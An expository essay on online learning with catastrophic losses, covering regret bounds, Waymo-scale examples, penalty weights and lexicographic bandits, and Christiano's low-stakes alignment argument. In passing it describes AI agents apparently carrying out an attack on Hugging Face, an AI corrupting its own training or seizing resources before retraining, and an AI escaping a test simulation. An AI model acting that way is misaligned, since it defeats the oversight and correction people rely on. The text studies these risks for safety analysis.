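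Waymo provides more than 500,000 rides a week, according to Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*. Data from California's regulator make the company's figure plausible. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites 1,528,823 driverless rides in that state alone in September, or about 357,000 a week.

We can express $M$ in money by letting a catastrophe be one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) describes how analysts should value the deaths that a regulation or investment would prevent. The department's current figure, for analyses with a base year of 2025, is \$14.2 million per death. With $M=1{,}000{,}000$, one unit of loss is then worth \$14.20, which is the cost of the worst ordinary ride, and the tolerance of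 0.1 is \$1.42 per ride.

If Waymo continues to provide 500,000 rides a week and each ride counts as one round, reaching the horizons would take the following times. The comparison depends only on the number of rides, not on how Waymo's software learns or how often its cars kill anyone.

| Guarantee, for $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Time at 500,000 rides a week |
|---|---|
| Plain arithmetic, exactly one catastrophe | 20 weeks |
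| AdaHedge, one catastrophic round | 2.5 years |
| Hedge, expected loss | 4.4 million years |
| Hedge, realised loss with 99 per cent confidence | 26 million years |
| Exp3, expected loss | about 180 million years |

For a crash that kills ten people, the arithmetic horizon grows tenfold, to just under four years, while Hedge's horizon grows a hundredfold, to 440 million years.

A growing fleet would not help much. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo's weekly rides rose from about 50,000 in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in early 2026. If weekly rides kept growing tenfold every two years, the total number of rides would reach Hedge's horizon in a little over 13 years, when Waymo would be giving about 300 rides a week to every person on Earth.

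Counting every steering decision as a round doesn't help either. Suppose a ride contains 1,000 decisions. To keep the same tolerance per ride, the designer has to set the tolerance per decision to a thousandth of that amount. The arithmetic horizon is still ten million rides, but Hedge's horizon becomes a million times longer in decisions, and so a thousand times longer in rides. The worst case now includes a possible catastrophe at every decision instead of one per ride.

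### Christiano's low-stakes argument

With losses of at most 1, Hedge reaches a tolerance of 0.1 after only 115 rounds. Paul Christiano uses the fact that amortization works well for small losses in an argument about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the average behaviour over a long period matters. In such a situation, he argues, the main difficulty is finding a good training objective. The system may behave badly for a while on unfamiliar inputs, but people can retrain it before the damage adds up.

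Christiano's formal version starts with a limit on the harm from one decision. At step $t$ the system produces an output $y_t$. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the output is $y$ and the system is aligned at every later step. He assumes that $U_t$ differs by at most $\rho$ between any two outputs. This bound is the effective loss range in other units, but because $U_t$ includes the whole future, $\rho$ also has to cover permanent damage, which the standard model of online learning leaves out.

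The next premise is that people can train the system on everything up to step $t$ before it makes the decision at step $t+k$. Christiano calls $k$ the latency. The premise fails if the system can corrupt its own training or seize resources within those $k$ steps, because then retraining may come too late or not at all.

He then supposes that the designer has a perfect objective and can compute $U_t$ exactly. Let $y_t^*$ be the output of an aligned model. Since $U_t$ assumes aligned behaviour from the next step on, $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)=U_t(y_t)$. When we add up the steps, neighbouring terms cancel, and

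$$U_0(y_0^*)-U_T(y_T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\big).$$

The left-hand side is the utility lost over the whole deployment, compared with a system aligned from the start. The right-hand side is a sum of one-step losses, so it has the form of a regret. If the loss is convex and the aligned model is fixed, stochastic gradient descent (online gradient descent with noisy estimates of the gradient) keeps this sum to at most a constant times $\rho k\sqrt T$. Christiano works through the case $k=1$ and expects longer delays to be basically the same.

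A designer can reduce the effect of delay on Hedge's regret bound by running $k$ copies of the algorithm in turn, so that each copy receives its feedback before it plays again. Each copy plays $T/k$ rounds, so their combined regret is at most $k\cdot\rho\sqrt{(T/k)\ln N/2}$. This bound grows with $\sqrt k$ instead of $k$, but it is still proportional to the loss range $\rho$.

Christiano says his bound is meaningful only if $\rho k$, the total damage that AI systems can do before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake. He splits alignment into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes, and does not claim that averaging solves the second. He starts with the low-stakes problem because he knows how to define it.

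An attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gives an idea of how long $k$ can be. The attack began on 11 July and ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The AI company OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had likely carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Retraining in response could not begin until OpenAI knew whose agents were involved, so $k$ was at least the number of decisions that the agents made in the nine days between the start of the attack and the attribution.

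At Waymo's rate, nine days is about 643,000 rides. If no ride could do more than 14.20 dollars of damage, $\rho k$ would be about 9 million dollars. Hong reports that investors valued Waymo at 126 billion dollars in February, so by that rough measure of the value at stake, Christiano's condition holds comfortably. If any ride could kill someone, $\rho k$ would be about 9 trillion dollars, more than 70 times the valuation. Few of those rides would be fatal, but a low accident rate does not lower $\rho$, because the condition depends on how much damage a single decision could do.

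### Objections to the low-stakes argument

The regret bound in Christiano's argument holds only for convex losses, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. Christiano accepts that nobody can easily prove such a bound for neural networks, but he argues that failing to find the optimum hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparator is the best model that training can find. A satisfactory alignment method would also need an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. Christiano says the experiments he knows of broadly fit the theory, and he would revise his view if other experiments did not.

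This reply works for comparing two models from the same training process, but it is much weaker as a limit on harm. On the dial with a sudden jump, gradient descent can get stuck above the threshold and cause a breakdown in every round. Its regret might still be zero when measured against the best setting it can reach from there.

A more technical objection is that the aligned model in the argument may change from step to step, whereas standard regret uses a fixed comparator. Christiano suggests comparing the system with the single most competent aligned model at the end of training, although he expects that to be somewhat harder. He also concedes that nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly, partly because the effects of some decisions only appear years later. He instead suggests asking for a system that does as well as an aligned one in subjective expectation. Late feedback also makes $k$ larger,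 which makes the condition on $\rho k$ harder to meet.

A deployment can be unsafe even when the stakes at each step are low. Christiano imagines safeguards that slow every large change, so that it has to happen in thousands of tiny pieces. If people cannot understand the pieces, the objective may not count the harm in them, and the situation can deteriorate even though the system does well by that objective. The training method itself may also raise the stakes. Christiano answers that low stakes are an assumption about the problem, so a designer whose algorithm creates new dangers has to deal with them separately. He admits that this does not fully close the loophole, because $U_t$ depends on the training procedure.

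### What amortization assumes about later rounds

Even the shortest horizon applies only if play continues. If a catastrophe ends the game, its loss is averaged only over the rounds played so far. A fatal crash on ride 100,000 followed by a permanent shutdown leaves an average loss of 10 units per ride, a hundred times the tolerance.

Regulators can halt a company's operations well before it has completed enough rounds to amortize a catastrophic loss. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents on 5 and 6 November 2026, according to СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides in every market that had them but continued to offer rides on city streets. A department spokesman mentioned a similar incident on 18 May, almost six months before the ban.

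Later rounds must also be comparable with earlier ones. If a company uses its record on quiet streets to justify driving on freeways, the new rounds may have a larger worst possible loss $M$. If $M$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, the bound on average regret, $M\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$, stays constant, and the number of rounds needed to amortize one catastrophe grows in proportion to the number already played.

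Amortizing a catastrophe over many rounds also requires later rounds to count as much as early ones. At 500,000 rides a week, the tolerance of 1.42 dollars per ride is about 37 million dollars a year. If we discount future years at 3 per cent, that allowance is worth about 1.2 billion dollars today, however long the service runs, which would cover about 87 deaths at the official value. Hedge's bound reaches the tolerance only after allowing 11.5 million deaths, so with discounting, the allowance from later rounds never grows large enough to cover the losses the bound permits.

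The last premise is that the people who bear the loss share in the later gains. Suppose the same people take all the rides, and each ride gives a rider a benefit worth 1.42 dollars and a one-in-ten-million risk of death. At the official value, the benefit and the risk balance, and each rider might reasonably accept both before anyone knows who will die. But a rider who dies gets no benefit from the next ten million rides. Compensation can pass some of the gains to the family, who have also suffered a loss, but not to the person who died.

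The premise is weaker still for people who never ride in the cars. The California department justified its freeway ban by citing Waymo cars that had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers in them. Road workers bear part of the risk while passengers receive the benefit, even if the average loss per ride falls.

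## Whether a larger finite penalty limits the number of catastrophes

A designer who does not want to average a death over ten million rides can ask for a limit on the number of deaths instead. The usual method is to give the algorithm a very large loss for each catastrophe. For Hedge in the running example, raising this penalty from 100 to a billion lowers the theorem's upper bound on the number of catastrophes from about 11,100 to 1,073, and raising it further barely changes the bound.

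### A meaningful safety claim

In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In his model, the learner fails immediately if it causes a catastrophe. He describes its performance with two numbers, the probability of failure and the total reward if it does not fail. Regret combines the two into one number, so good ordinary performance can offset catastrophes.

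The catastrophe count is the expected number of catastrophes over all $T$ rounds. We can call a safety claim meaningful if it limits this count to at most some $\delta$ well below 1. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then also at most $\delta$. With $\delta=0.01$ and a million rounds, the average risk per round can be at most one in a hundred million.

Plaut and colleagues define the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximize the product of these payoffs. When the total risk across rounds is small, one minus this product is close to the expected number of catastrophes. The product falls quickly as the total risk grows. If 1,073 expected catastrophes are spread evenly over independent rounds, the chance of avoiding all of them is about $e^{-1073}$.

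A high expected count does not always mean a high probability of catastrophe, though. If one run in 10,000 had a catastrophe in every one of its million rounds and the other runs had none, the expected count would be 100, but the probability of any catastrophe would be only 0.0001. Limiting the expected count is therefore stricter than necessary for keeping that probability low, but it is the limit we can get from regret bounds, because they apply to expected totals.

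### Converting regret into a catastrophe count

Suppose that one option never causes a catastrophe and has no ordinary losses either. Its total loss is zero, so the learner's regret against it equals the learner's total expected loss. If $C$ is the catastrophe count, that total is at least $MC$. A regret bound $R$ therefore gives

$$C\;\le\;\frac RM.$$

To support a meaningful claim with $\delta=0.01$, the regret bound would have to be at most $0.01M$, or 10,000 in ordinary units. Hedge's bound of $1{,}073M$ is more than 100,000 times that limit.

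Dividing all losses by a constant $k$ changes the regret bound to $R/k$ and the loss from a catastrophe to $M/k$. Their ratio stays the same, so Hedge's bound allows 1,073 catastrophes whatever the units.

Orabona calls algorithms such as AdaHedge "scale-free" because their weights do not depend on the units in which losses are measured. According to Moulin and colleagues, a general method can make most other algorithms scale-free, but it adds a term as large as the biggest one-round regret. In our example, this term could be as large as the loss from one more catastrophe.

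The conversion also requires a comparator with no catastrophes. If the comparator has $C_u$ catastrophes and no other losses, the limit rises to $R/M+C_u$. Christiano assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophe, whatever nature does. A commenter on his post points out that this is a strong assumption, because if the judge looks only at outcomes, there can be environments that produce a catastrophe whatever the agent does.

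### Adding a penalty to the ordinary loss

Most options have ordinary losses as well as a risk of catastrophe. Let $r_{t,i}$ be the ordinary loss of option $i$ in round $t$, between 0 and 1, and let $c_{t,i}$ be 1 if the option causes a catastrophe and 0 if not. The designer gives the algorithm the loss

$$\ell_{t,i}=r_{t,i}+B\,c_{t,i},$$

where $B$ is the penalty weight. Unlike the true cost $M$, the designer can set $B$ to any finite number.

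These losses lie between 0 and $B+1$, so Hedge's regret is at most $(B+1)\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. Let $\hat r$ be the learner's total expected ordinary loss and $r_u$ the total ordinary loss of a catastrophe-free option. The regret against that option is $\hat r+BC-r_u$, and hence

$$BC\;\le\;(B+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}2}+r_u-\hat r.$$

The difference $r_u-\hat r$ is at most $T$, because the safe option can lose at most 1 per round and the learner at least 0. Dividing by $B$ gives

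$$C\;\le\;\Big(1+\frac1B\Big)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}2}+\frac TB.$$

The same regret bound also limits how much ordinary loss the penalty adds. Since $BC$ cannot be negative, $\hat r-r_u$ is at most $(B+1)\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$.

| Penalty weight $B$ | Catastrophes allowed | Ordinary regret allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,084 | 108,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,074 | 1,074,000 |
| $10^6$ | 1,074 | $1.07\times10^9$ |
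| $10^9$ | 1,073 | $1.07\times10^{12}$ |

The term $T/B$ reflects how many catastrophes lower ordinary losses can offset. Suppose a safe option loses 1 in every round, while another has no ordinary losses but fails once in a thousand rounds. With $B=100$, the dangerous option loses an average of 0.1 per round, so a learner that has identified the better option will choose it and cause a thousand catastrophes in a million rounds. With $B=10{,}000$, the dangerous option's average loss is 10 per round, so the learner will choose the safe one.

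Once $B$ exceeds $T$, one catastrophe adds more loss than all $T=10^6$ rounds of the worst ordinary losses, so the best option in hindsight is always free of catastrophes. To get $T/B$ down to 0.01, the designer needs $B=10^8$.

The term $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, about 1,073, is the cost of learning which options are dangerous. Raising $B$ does not lower it, because the recommended learning rate shrinks as the penalty grows. A catastrophe lowers the logarithm of an option's raw weight by

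$$\eta B=\frac B{B+1}\sqrt{\frac{8\ln N}T}.$$

This is about 0.0043 for both $B=1{,}000$ and $B=10^9$, so the learner still has about 537 catastrophes if nine options fail in every round.

Ordinary losses, by contrast, affect the weights less as $B$ rises. No learner can lose more than $T$ to them, so from about $B=931$ the theorem no longer constrains ordinary performance. Hedge's actual performance also worsens. In the earlier game without catastrophes, where nine options lose 1 in every round, Hedge with $B=1{,}000$ has a regret of about 510,000.

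### When a finite penalty is enough

Engineers often train controllers with large penalties for failure, and *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem that supports this practice for deterministic systems. In some states the system has already failed, such as when a robot has fallen over. In others failure has become unavoidable, such as when the robot is leaning too far to recover. The paper proves that there is always a finite penalty for which every optimal controller avoids failure from any state where that is still possible. The controller also performs its task as well as any safe controller can, and both properties hold for all larger penalties.

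The required penalty depends partly on how long after the controller's fatal choice the failure occurs, because the model discounts future penalties. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the penalty for a fall 500 steps later counts for only about 0.7 per cent of its nominal value. The designer would have to make the penalty about 150 times larger to compensate.

This theorem guarantees that the optimal controller gains nothing by failing, but it does not limit how often a controller fails while it is still learning. Massiani and colleagues say explicitly that they do not focus on learning safely. They also warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration or numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

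### The penalty with a first-order bound

The learning term of 1,073 comes from a bound that makes no use of the safe option's low loss. A first-order bound, in which the best option's total loss replaces the number of rounds, does much better. The catastrophe-free option loses at most $T$ in total, whatever the penalty. With a range of $B+1$, the first-order bound for Hedge becomes

$$C\;\le\;\frac TB+\sqrt{2\Big(1+\frac1B\Big)\frac TB\ln N}+\Big(1+\frac1B\Big)\ln N.$$

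The middle term now vanishes along with $T/B$ as the penalty grows, and only $\ln N$ remains.

| Penalty weight $B$ | Catastrophes allowed | Ordinary regret allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,218 | 21,800 |
| 1,000 | 1,070 | 70,200 |
| $10^6$ | 5.4 | 4.4 million |
| $10^9$ | 2.4 | 2.4 billion |

In this case, a larger penalty greatly reduces the number of catastrophes allowed, but not below $\ln N$, about 2.3. This is close to 1.93, the lower limit for any algorithm.

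As the penalty $B$ grows, the bound on catastrophes still falls while the bound on ordinary regret rises. At $B=1{,}000$, the ordinary regret is at most 0.07 per round, which might be acceptable, but the bound allows 1,070 catastrophes. At a penalty of about 116,000, the guarantee for ordinary losses becomes vacuous, and the bound still allows 17 catastrophes.

### Separate limits on loss and catastrophes

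If one fixed penalty cannot serve both purposes, an algorithm could track ordinary losses and catastrophes separately. Researchers study this as online learning with constraints. In each round, the adversary chooses a loss function and a constraint function, and the learner violates the constraint if its decision makes the constraint function positive. Catastrophes fit this model because the expected number in a round is a linear function of the learner's probabilities.

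The way the algorithm adds up violations determines whether safe rounds can offset a catastrophe. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) distinguishes the plain sum, in which negative values offset positive ones, from "hard" violation, which counts only the positive values. If a catastrophe scores 1 and a round with a safety margin scores −0.001, then in the plain sum a thousand safe rounds cancel one catastrophe, so the catastrophe is still amortized. Hard violation prevents this by ignoring the negative scores.

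The achievable bounds also depend on the comparator. Mannor and colleagues proved that a learner cannot always keep both its regret and its cumulative violation sublinear if the comparator only has to satisfy the constraint on average over the whole game. Later algorithms use a comparator that satisfies it in every round, as our catastrophe-free option does. According to *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025), an algorithm by Sinha and Vaze keeps both regret and violation to order $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors in the violation. The paper's own algorithm makes the violation bound hold after every round, without knowing the horizon in advance.

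This removes the trade-off in the first table, because ordinary regret no longer grows with a penalty weight. But it does not produce a meaningful safety claim, because $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 in the running example and the bound still allows on the order of a thousand catastrophes.

### Capping and compressing the loss

A designer could also reduce the range directly by capping every loss at, say, 100. This has the same effect as choosing $B=100$, because ordinary losses stay the same and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 instead of a million. Hedge's regret bound falls from about 1.07 billion to about 107,000. But to convert regret into a number of catastrophes, we now divide by 100 instead of a million, so the learning term is still 1,073. The temptation term rises to 10,000.

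Taking logarithms has a similar effect. If the algorithm receives $\ln(1+\ell)$ instead of $\ell$, a catastrophe becomes a loss of 13.8, only about 20 times the worst ordinary loss, which becomes 0.69. The bound then allows about 51,000 catastrophes. The logarithm also shrinks the differences between catastrophes. A loss of ten million, ten times the original catastrophe, becomes 16.1, only 17 per cent more than 13.8.

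The cap can even make an infinite expected loss appear finite. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) observes that bounding the rewards is one way to assume that the learner can recover from any error. In the paper's model, the learner sees an input and either abstains, which gives a reward of 0, or acts, which gives a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Suppose the reward falls steadily as inputs become less familiar, and very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance from familiar ones is infinite. A learner that always acts in the first round then has infinite expected regret. If losses were capped at 100, its expected regret in that round would be at most 100, although its decision and the resulting harm would be the same.

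Capping is useful for stabilizing an algorithm. Moulin and colleagues describe a technique by Cutkosky that shrinks a new record loss to the size of the previous record before the algorithm uses it. After a game with losses of at most 1, the update would use a loss of 1 for the first catastrophe. This prevents an extreme update from which the algorithm might never recover. The proof then adds back the amount removed from each loss. These corrections add up to at most the largest loss in the game, because each one is no larger than the increase from the old record to the new one. The bound on the true regret therefore contains an extra $M$. A second catastrophe of the same size is not shrunk, because it doesn't set a new record.

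### A capped penalty that keeps the right optimum

*Online Learning 2*, a post on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, makes better use of a cap. It describes Jessica Taylor's idea for a learner that tests the options for a while and then picks one to deploy. Catastrophes during testing do no harm, because the tests are simulations or human overseers only evaluate what the learner proposes. The cap makes testing much shorter without changing which options are good enough to deploy.

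Each test draws an input $x$, such as a traffic situation, from the distribution $p$ that the learner will face in deployment. Option $i$ earns a reward $R(x,i)$ of at most $b$ and runs a risk of catastrophe $C(x,i)$. Its payoff is $R(x,i)-C(x,i)/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the designer's risk tolerance, so $1/\tau$ plays the part of $B$. The learner wants to find an option whose average payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with a probability of at most $\varphi$ of getting it wrong. With a standard algorithm, the number of tests is of order

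$$\frac{N\,(b+1/\tau)^2\ln(1/\varphi)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

As with UCB1, the bound depends on the square of the payoff range because of Hoeffding's inequality. A large penalty makes that range very large, and the learner needs many ordinary inputs before it meets one of the few that lead to a catastrophe.

Taylor proposes looking for those inputs deliberately. Let $q_i(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ given that option $i$ causes a catastrophe. The learner does not know $q_i$ but has a guess $\hat q_i$. This guess must contain a "grain of truth" (the post's term), meaning that, for some known number $a$, it assigns every input at least $1/a$ of its probability under $q_i$.

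The learner draws one input $x$ from $p$ to measure the reward and another, $x'$, from $\hat q_i$ to measure the risk. Because it looks at dangerous inputs far more often than they occur, it multiplies the penalty by $p(x')/\hat q_i(x')$ to correct for this. It then caps the result, which gives the payoff

$$R(x,i)-\min\Big\{a(b+\varepsilon),\;\frac{p(x')\,C(x',i)}{\hat q_i(x')\,\tau}\Big\}.$$

The number of tests is now of order

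$$\frac{N\,\big(b+a(b+\varepsilon)\big)^2\ln(1/\varphi)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

and the risk tolerance no longer appears.

To see why the cap does no harm, let $P_i$ be option $i$'s true average penalty in deployment. By the definition of $q_i$, the corrected penalty for an input $x'$ is $P_i\,q_i(x')/\hat q_i(x')$, which is at most $aP_i$. If $P_i$ is at most $b+\varepsilon$, the corrected penalty never exceeds the cap, so the learner estimates the option's true payoff.

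If $P_i$ is larger than $b+\varepsilon$, the cap may lower the average penalty, but not below $b+\varepsilon$. For each input $x'$, $\hat q_i(x')$ times the capped penalty is the smaller of $a\,\hat q_i(x')(b+\varepsilon)$ and $P_i\,q_i(x')$. Both are at least $q_i(x')(b+\varepsilon)$, so summing over all inputs gives an average penalty of at least $b+\varepsilon$. Since the reward is at most $b$, the option's average payoff in the capped problem is $-\varepsilon$ or worse. The post assumes that some option carries no risk, so with non-negative rewards its payoff is at least 0. The dangerous option is therefore at least $\varepsilon$ worse and does not qualify.

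Capping at 100 failed in the earlier example because a rare failure still added little to the average loss. Here the learner corrects for rarity before capping. This turns a rare catastrophe into a frequent, moderate penalty that still outweighs any reward after the cap is applied.

The capped version can require far fewer tests. Suppose there are ten options, rewards of at most 1, $\varepsilon=0.1$, a 1 per cent chance of error, and a penalty of a million. Leaving out constants, the standard formula requires about $4.6\times10^{15}$ tests. The capped version requires about 57 million if the guess is right to within a factor of $a=100$.

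### From the chosen option to a safety claim

The chosen option can still carry some risk. Its average payoff is above $-\varepsilon$, so its risk per decision is below $(b+\varepsilon)\tau$. With a penalty of a million, this allows up to 1.1 catastrophes in a million deployed decisions, which is the temptation term again. A penalty of 110 million lowers the figure to 0.01. Raising the penalty this much would multiply the number of tests by about 12,000 under the standard formula, but would require no extra tests under the capped formula.

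The chance $\varphi$ of choosing a bad option also adds to the expected count of catastrophes. If $\varphi$ is 1 per cent and a bad option might fail every time, this adds up to 10,000. Lowering $\varphi$ to $10^{-8}$ brings this contribution down to at most 0.01 as well. The tests take place where catastrophes are harmless, and their number grows only fourfold, to about 230 million, because $\varphi$ appears only inside a logarithm. The total expected count is then at most 0.02, so under these assumptions a finite penalty does support a meaningful safety claim.

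The post acknowledges that its assumptions are demanding. It may be very difficult to find a guess that contains a grain of truth for every option and every input. If the guess gives some catastrophic input a probability of zero, no value of $a$ is large enough. The designer also has to know the distribution of inputs in deployment. If an AI system can escape the simulation, failures during testing are no longer harmless.

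One commenter asks whether the method does more than test an option repeatedly. According to the reply, the number of tests needed for repeated testing would depend on $1/\tau$, whereas for the new method it depends on $a$. The reply also describes the square of $a$ in the formula as "almost certainly unnecessary".

The sequel, *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, drops the separate testing phase and lets an adversary choose the inputs. The post says that with a risk tolerance $\tau$ around $10^{-20}$, Exp3's regret would contain an "unacceptable factor" of $1/\tau$. It again caps the penalty, this time at $z$, and proves that both regret and the number of harmless exploration steps are of order $T^{5/6}$. For a million rounds, $T^{5/6}$ is 100,000, ignoring constant factors.

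In this version, the exploration rule, rather than the cap, prevents catastrophes. The learner receives estimates that never understate how often it should check an option, and it always explores when the risk exceeds $z\tau$. Every deployed decision therefore has a risk of at most $z\tau$, however badly the algorithm learns. According to the post, such estimates would be very hard to obtain.

### Whether a vacuous bound means a dangerous algorithm

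An algorithm with a bound of 1,073 catastrophes may cause none, because the bound limits the worst case and most data are not the worst case. De Rooij and colleagues note that data are often easy in practice. For example, Follow-the-Leader has a poor worst-case guarantee, but they show that its regret is never more than $M$ times the number of rounds in which the lead changes. If the losses are independent draws from fixed distributions and one option has the lowest expected loss, the lead almost surely changes only a finite number of times.

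In the earlier sequence where nine options fail in every round, Follow-the-Leader causes an expected 0.9 catastrophes and Hedge causes 537, so choosing between them by their worst-case bounds would have led to Hedge, the worse choice on this sequence.

Penalties also have some experimental support. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks, in which penalty methods found controllers that satisfied the constraints and outperformed algorithms designed for constrained problems. A designer may reasonably prefer such evidence to a theorem that assumes an adversary the system will never face.

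The objection is therefore correct, but it does not establish the missing safety claim. A safety claim that relies on easy data is only as reliable as the assumption that the data are easy. Even if that assumption holds, the theorem may not be precise enough to rule out a catastrophe. De Rooij and colleagues count the first round as a change of leader, so their bound for Follow-the-Leader is never below $M$ and allows one catastrophe even on the easiest data.

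## Whether a lexicographic penalty limits the number of catastrophes

If the penalty for a catastrophe is finite, enough ordinary loss will outweigh it. A designer who rejects every such trade-off can instead use a lexicographic penalty, which ranks any reduction in catastrophes above any ordinary gain. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use the next letter only to break ties.

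### The order and the axiom it gives up

We can describe each option by a pair $(p,r)$, where $p$ is its probability of catastrophe in a round and $r$ is its expected ordinary loss, between 0 and 1. The pair $(p,r)$ ranks above $(p',r')$ if

$$p<p',\qquad\text{or}\qquad p=p'\ \text{ and }\ r<r'.$$

The cost of a catastrophe, $M$, does not appear in this definition.

In expected utility theory, anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms ranks gambles by the average of some utility function. The lexicographic order satisfies three of them: it ranks any two options, it contains no cycles, and mixing two options with the same third one never reverses their ranking. It violates the fourth, continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires that a gamble between A and C still beats B when the chance of C is small enough. Suppose A and B carry no chance of catastrophe,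 A has no ordinary loss, B has an ordinary loss of 1, and C is a certain catastrophe. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of C then makes the gamble worse than B, because the lexicographic order compares the chance of catastrophe before ordinary loss.

Assigning one real number to each option cannot reproduce this order on all possible pairs. For each $p$, the numbers for $(p,0)$ and $(p,1)$ would have to differ, and the intervals between them could not overlap for different values of $p$. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because $p$ can be any real number between 0 and 1, and there are more of these than there are fractions.

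### When a finite penalty gives the same ranking

With a finite list of options, a large enough penalty reproduces the lexicographic order. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest positive difference between two options' catastrophe probabilities, and suppose the designer ranks options by $r+Bp$, with lower values better. If two options differ in risk, the riskier one has an extra penalty of at least $B\gamma$, while its ordinary loss can be lower by at most 1. If $B$ is above $1/\gamma$, the safer option therefore always ranks ahead, and options with equal risks are ranked by ordinary loss. For risks of 0, 0.001 and 0.1, any $B$ above 1,000 is enough.

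The earlier condition that $B$ exceed $T$ is the same rule applied in hindsight. Each option causes a whole number of catastrophes, so two options' failure rates over $T$ rounds are either equal or differ by at least $1/T$.

When a setting can vary continuously, there may be no finite penalty that leads to the same choice as the lexicographic rule. Suppose setting $x$ has catastrophe probability $x^2$ and ordinary loss $1-x$. The lexicographically best setting is 0. A designer who gives catastrophes a penalty of $B$ and minimizes $1-x+Bx^2$ chooses $x=1/(2B)$, which is above 0 for every finite $B$. But the practical difference is tiny. With $B=1{,}000{,}000$, the chosen setting has a catastrophe probability of $2.5\times10^{-13}$ per round, or 0.00000025 expected catastrophes in a million rounds.

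Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Lipschitz Bandits*, define a trade-off parameter $\lambda_*$ that tells us how large the penalty has to be. In our terms, it is the most ordinary loss that any riskier option saves per unit of added risk. With $(p_*,r_*)$ for the lexicographically best option,

$$\lambda_*=\max_{i:\,p_i>p_*}\frac{r_*-r_i}{p_i-p_*},$$

or 0 if no riskier option saves anything. The best option also minimizes $r+Bp$ exactly when $B$ is at least $\lambda_*$. On the dial, the ratio is $x/x^2=1/x$, which grows without limit near 0. Xue and colleagues give a similar example to show that $\lambda_*$ can be infinite when there are infinitely many options.

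### One regret for each objective

Because a single number cannot represent the order, researchers measure a separate regret for each objective. They mostly study bandit problems in which every option has fixed but unknown averages. If the learner chooses option $a_t$ in round $t$, its two regrets are

$$R^{\text{cat}}_T=\sum_{t=1}^T(p_{a_t}-p_*),\qquad R^{\text{ord}}_T=\sum_{t=1}^T(r_{a_t}-r_*).$$

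When the best option is safe, the expected catastrophe regret is simply the catastrophe count.

Ordinary regret can be negative. A learner that takes a risky shortcut in every round, saving 0.5 each time, has an ordinary regret of −500,000 after a million rounds. Hüyük and Tekin (2019), in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, therefore also define a "priority-based" regret, which counts ordinary loss only in rounds when the chosen option is as safe as the best one. In their view, ordinary loss does not matter in a round when the learner takes an unnecessary risk. Xue and colleagues consider this measure inaccurate because it leaves out losses that the learner incurs.

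Hüyük and Tekin also describe what they call the identifiability problem. Suppose two options are equally safe and one has a lower ordinary loss. The learner can find out which has the lower loss, but it can never be certain that the two are equally safe, because a difference in risk might be too small to detect. So without prior knowledge, it cannot identify the lexicographically best option with high confidence.

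In *Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandit with Lexicographically Ordered and Satisficing Objectives*, Hüyük and Tekin (2021) accept options that are nearly best. They prove an upper bound on regret of order $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and a lower bound of the same order.

A rough calculation explains the exponent. Estimating an option's averages to within $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ trials. A learner that treats differences below $\epsilon$ as ties can lose up to $\epsilon$ in every later round, or $\epsilon T$ in total. The loss from the trials and the loss from the ties are equal at $\epsilon=T^{-1/3}$, where each is $T^{2/3}$. In the running example, $\epsilon$ is 0.01, so the learner may treat a one-in-a-hundred risk of catastrophe as equal to no risk, which allows 10,000 catastrophes over a million rounds.

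### What the learner gains from knowing the trade-off

A designer who knows an upper limit $\lambda$ on $\lambda_*$ can do better. If an option is riskier than the best one by $d$, its ordinary loss is at most $\lambda d$ lower. The learner can therefore bound the ordinary advantage that might come from a difference in risk it has not yet detected.

Xue and colleagues' algorithms first drop the options that look clearly riskier, then compare the rest on ordinary loss, using a margin that grows with $\lambda$. Up to logarithmic factors, the catastrophe regret is of order $\sqrt{NT}$ and the ordinary regret is at most $1+\lambda$ times that. Xue and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches their best algorithm's dependence on $\lambda_*$ and $T$.

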